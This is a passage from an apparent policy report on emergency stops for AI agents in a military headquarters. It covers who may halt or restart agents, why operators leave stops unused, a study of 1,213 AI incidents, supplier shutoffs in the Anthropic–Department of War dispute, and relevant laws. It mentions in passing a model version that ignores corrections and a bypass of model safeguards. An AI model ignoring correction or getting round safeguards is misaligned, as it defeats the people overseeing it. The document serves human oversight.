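| Anyone in the command post | Revoke the supply and drone agents' credentials; the duty officer confirms the stop afterwards |
| Any member of the air-defence crew | Limit the battery's agent to incoming missiles, so that the crew decides about every aircraft |
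| The crew's commander | Switch the battery to its older automatic mode |
| The base commander or a named deputy | Turn the battery off |

A crew member who thinks the agent is about to fire at an airliner can prevent it at once, without exposing the base to missiles. Because a superior may be asleep or cut off, a crew member's request for the older automatic mode could take effect after 20 seconds unless the crew's commander refuses it. Turning the battery off is too dangerous to do just because nobody refused.

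A superior who disagrees with a junior's stop should still have to go through the restart procedure. Otherwise, anyone senior could undo the stop whenever they found it inconvenient. During an attack, both people who can approve a restart need to be at the battery.

### Why people leave stops unused

The riders who walked past the trapped man near Boston in February 2026 had a marked stop button and were allowed to press it. Perez notes that the transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to push the buttons. When the same escalator caught a second rider in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Two accidents can't show that the campaign made the difference, especially as the first happened before five in the morning, but reminders are inexpensive. Washington's transit authority, by contrast, once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear of pranks, and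 ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

Training alone doesn't solve the problem. When an aircraft's approach is unstable, for example because it is too fast or too high shortly before landing, the rules require the pilots to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. They are highly trained, have clear authority and know exactly when the rule applies. But most of the other 97% presumably end in safe landings, so ignoring the rule seems to work. An officer who has watched an agent's odd-looking orders turn out fine a hundred times will likewise learn not to stop it.

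Operators can also mistake a new fault for a familiar one. In 2014, control-room staff at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, received several high-pressure alarms and blamed them on a long-standing problem with condensed water in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers.

These failures to use the stop matter more than most of the engineering. If officers used it as rarely as pilots go around after an unstable approach, it would go unused 97% of the times it was needed, however well it was built.

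Training should therefore cover conditions that require a stop without further thought, such as a camera image that contradicts the report on which a convoy order is based. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. In aviation, automated warnings that are hard to ignore alert pilots to unstable approaches. The headquarters could use a spoken alert that repeats until the officer stops the agents or records a reason for letting them continue, so that doing nothing is no longer the easiest choice.

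Staff could test these arrangements with drills, feeding a false report to dummy agents on an ordinary night and timing how long someone takes to press the stop button. One drill a year isn't enough, because even 20 successful drills in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that staff use the stop at least 86% of the time. Some drills should continue into an hour of manual work, because people who dread working manually will hesitate to press the button.

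The remaining obstacle is that an officer who stops the agents needlessly can be blamed for the delay, whereas one who lets them run can blame the software. Commanders should promise in writing not to punish a stop made in good faith, and should review shifts when nobody stopped the agents as carefully as those when somebody did. Deliberate misuse can remain an offence. London's railway byelaws, for example, prohibit using an alarm "without reasonable cause".

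Commanders have their own reasons to hesitate before stopping an agent. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown creates a competitive disadvantage and disrupts operations. A general who gets a morning summary from the agents will feel some of that pressure to keep them running, and so will the general's duty officer.

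### What stopped harmful AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to try to measure how often anything halts an AI system that is doing harm. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified 1,400 incidents using definitions written beforehand. The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Fixed rules or Perez's own judgement resolved disagreements between the models.

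In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what ended the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

An intervention counts as a stop only if it comes before the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but that was too late, so the incident counts as "no stop".

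In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. For systems that act on their own, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

The 80% doesn't measure how often stops fail in general, because people rarely report stops that prevent harm. The classifications are also unreliable. The models' answers matched on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 difficult cases where the answers had matched and changed five. One rule put many doubtful cases in the "available but unused" group, so the 340 is probably too high. Another rule counted deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, which raised the 506.

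Most of the incidents involve misinformation, bias or fraud, which have little in common with the work of a headquarters. The 30 cases of missing technology are closer, but only six of them involved software agents. They fit what one would expect in a command system, where a commander can grant the authority to stop an agent by signing an order, but somebody still has to build the stop mechanism.

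### When the supplier can stop the agents

A supplier can halt a headquarters' agents by cutting off the model they run on. It may have good reason to, because it can compare faults across many customers and could discover before any duty officer that a new version ignores corrections. But it can't see the convoy, and it might cut off the model at the worst moment because of its own policy, a government order or a break-in.

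This power became an issue in the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic declined to remove two restrictions on the use of its model, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance of American citizens, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment. On 3 March 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, declared that buying from the company posed a supply-chain risk to national security.

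The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument about influence, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

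Anthropic's side argued that a government that finds a model unsuitable can simply not buy it, and that the department was punishing the company for disagreeing (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin heard a parallel case in California under a different law (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). In August, the California court found that the designation under that law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. It noted that the department had kept seeking a contract immediately after the designation, which does not suggest that it feared sabotage. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

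If a supplier can halt or change a model without the command's consent, the command depends on that supplier's judgement, security and government, whatever the supplier's motives. President Trump has ordered the armed forces to end this dependence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, calls for a guarantee that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by the reseller Carahsoft. It also orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains.

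A week later, the same government used a supplier's stop itself. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, which led the company to withdraw two models from everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding, while Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

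The government's best argument is speed, since a dangerous model can do harm during a legal dispute. Anthropic's best argument is that an order without published grounds is hard to check or limit. The process for restoring access was better designed than the stop, because Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass and access returned in stages.

A sensible contract for the headquarters would let the supplier raise an alarm but let only the command stop the agents. The supplier would have a direct line to the duty officer, who can already revoke the agents' credentials. The ban on unapproved changes also blocks urgent repairs, so an official who can approve them has to be reachable at any hour. Because a government can withdraw a model at 90 minutes' notice, staff should rehearse losing it and keep either a second supplier's model or an older version on local servers.

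### What the rules require

Few rules cover stopping or restarting AI agents. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the requirements in the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to systems in operation, and none of the 40 documents specifies who may authorise a restart. The survey probably isn't exhaustive, and it includes no military directives, so it doesn't show whether military rules have the same gaps.

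**US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09** (January 2023 version), on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating weapon functions. The department's 2020 AI principles say that AI must be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither document requires a stop path independent of the system, a maximum response time or a second person for restarts.

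The directive also doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons. That leaves out the headquarters cell's supply agents and surveillance drones, and Army Cyber Command's network defenders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring in at least the targeting agents. NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a US Senate panel has approved its own rules, but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

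**Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act** requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The company that provides the system must build this in. Under Article 26(5), an organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. The act doesn't define a safe state or specify what evidence justifies pressing the button.

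The act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's agents fall outside the act, though a civilian electricity operator's may fall within it. An army could still lose its supply of a general-purpose model that its agents run on, because Article 93 lets the Commission have such a model withdrawn from the market.

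**The AI Kill Switch Act**, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would give the government explicit power to order a stop. Large developers would have to be able to stop a model producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after an incident that meets the bill's definition. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. The bill would also require developers to preserve the model and its records, which the EU's stop-button rule doesn't require.

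DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the order would go to the company that operates the technology, so the stop would still depend on that company's cooperation. The order would also come after the incident, too late for a convoy with a four-minute deadline. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. If it passed, one government department could halt a model that another department's agents were using in combat.

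| Part of the stop | Directive 3000.09 and "governable" | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unintended behaviour | Left to the overseer | A defined incident that has already happened |
| Decision | Trained operators | The person assigned to oversight | The secretary of homeland security |
| Channel and final element | Deactivation procedures | A stop button or similar procedure | The developer's own controls |
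| Safe state | End the engagement or ask an operator | Required but not defined | Switching to a backup is one option |
| Restart | New tests after changes, but no rule on who approves | Nothing | No conditions |

California is at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of a kill switch, according to the announcement that Feldgoise and colleagues cite. The state would still have to decide who may use the switch, on what evidence, and how to restart a stopped system. A governor has no authority over federal forces, so the order could affect a military headquarters only through suppliers based in California.

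The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligent systems created in the United States. That is a reasonable doubt about a national switch, which can't reach a model running in another country, but it doesn't apply to a British headquarters stopping its own agents, because the headquarters would be revoking its own credentials.
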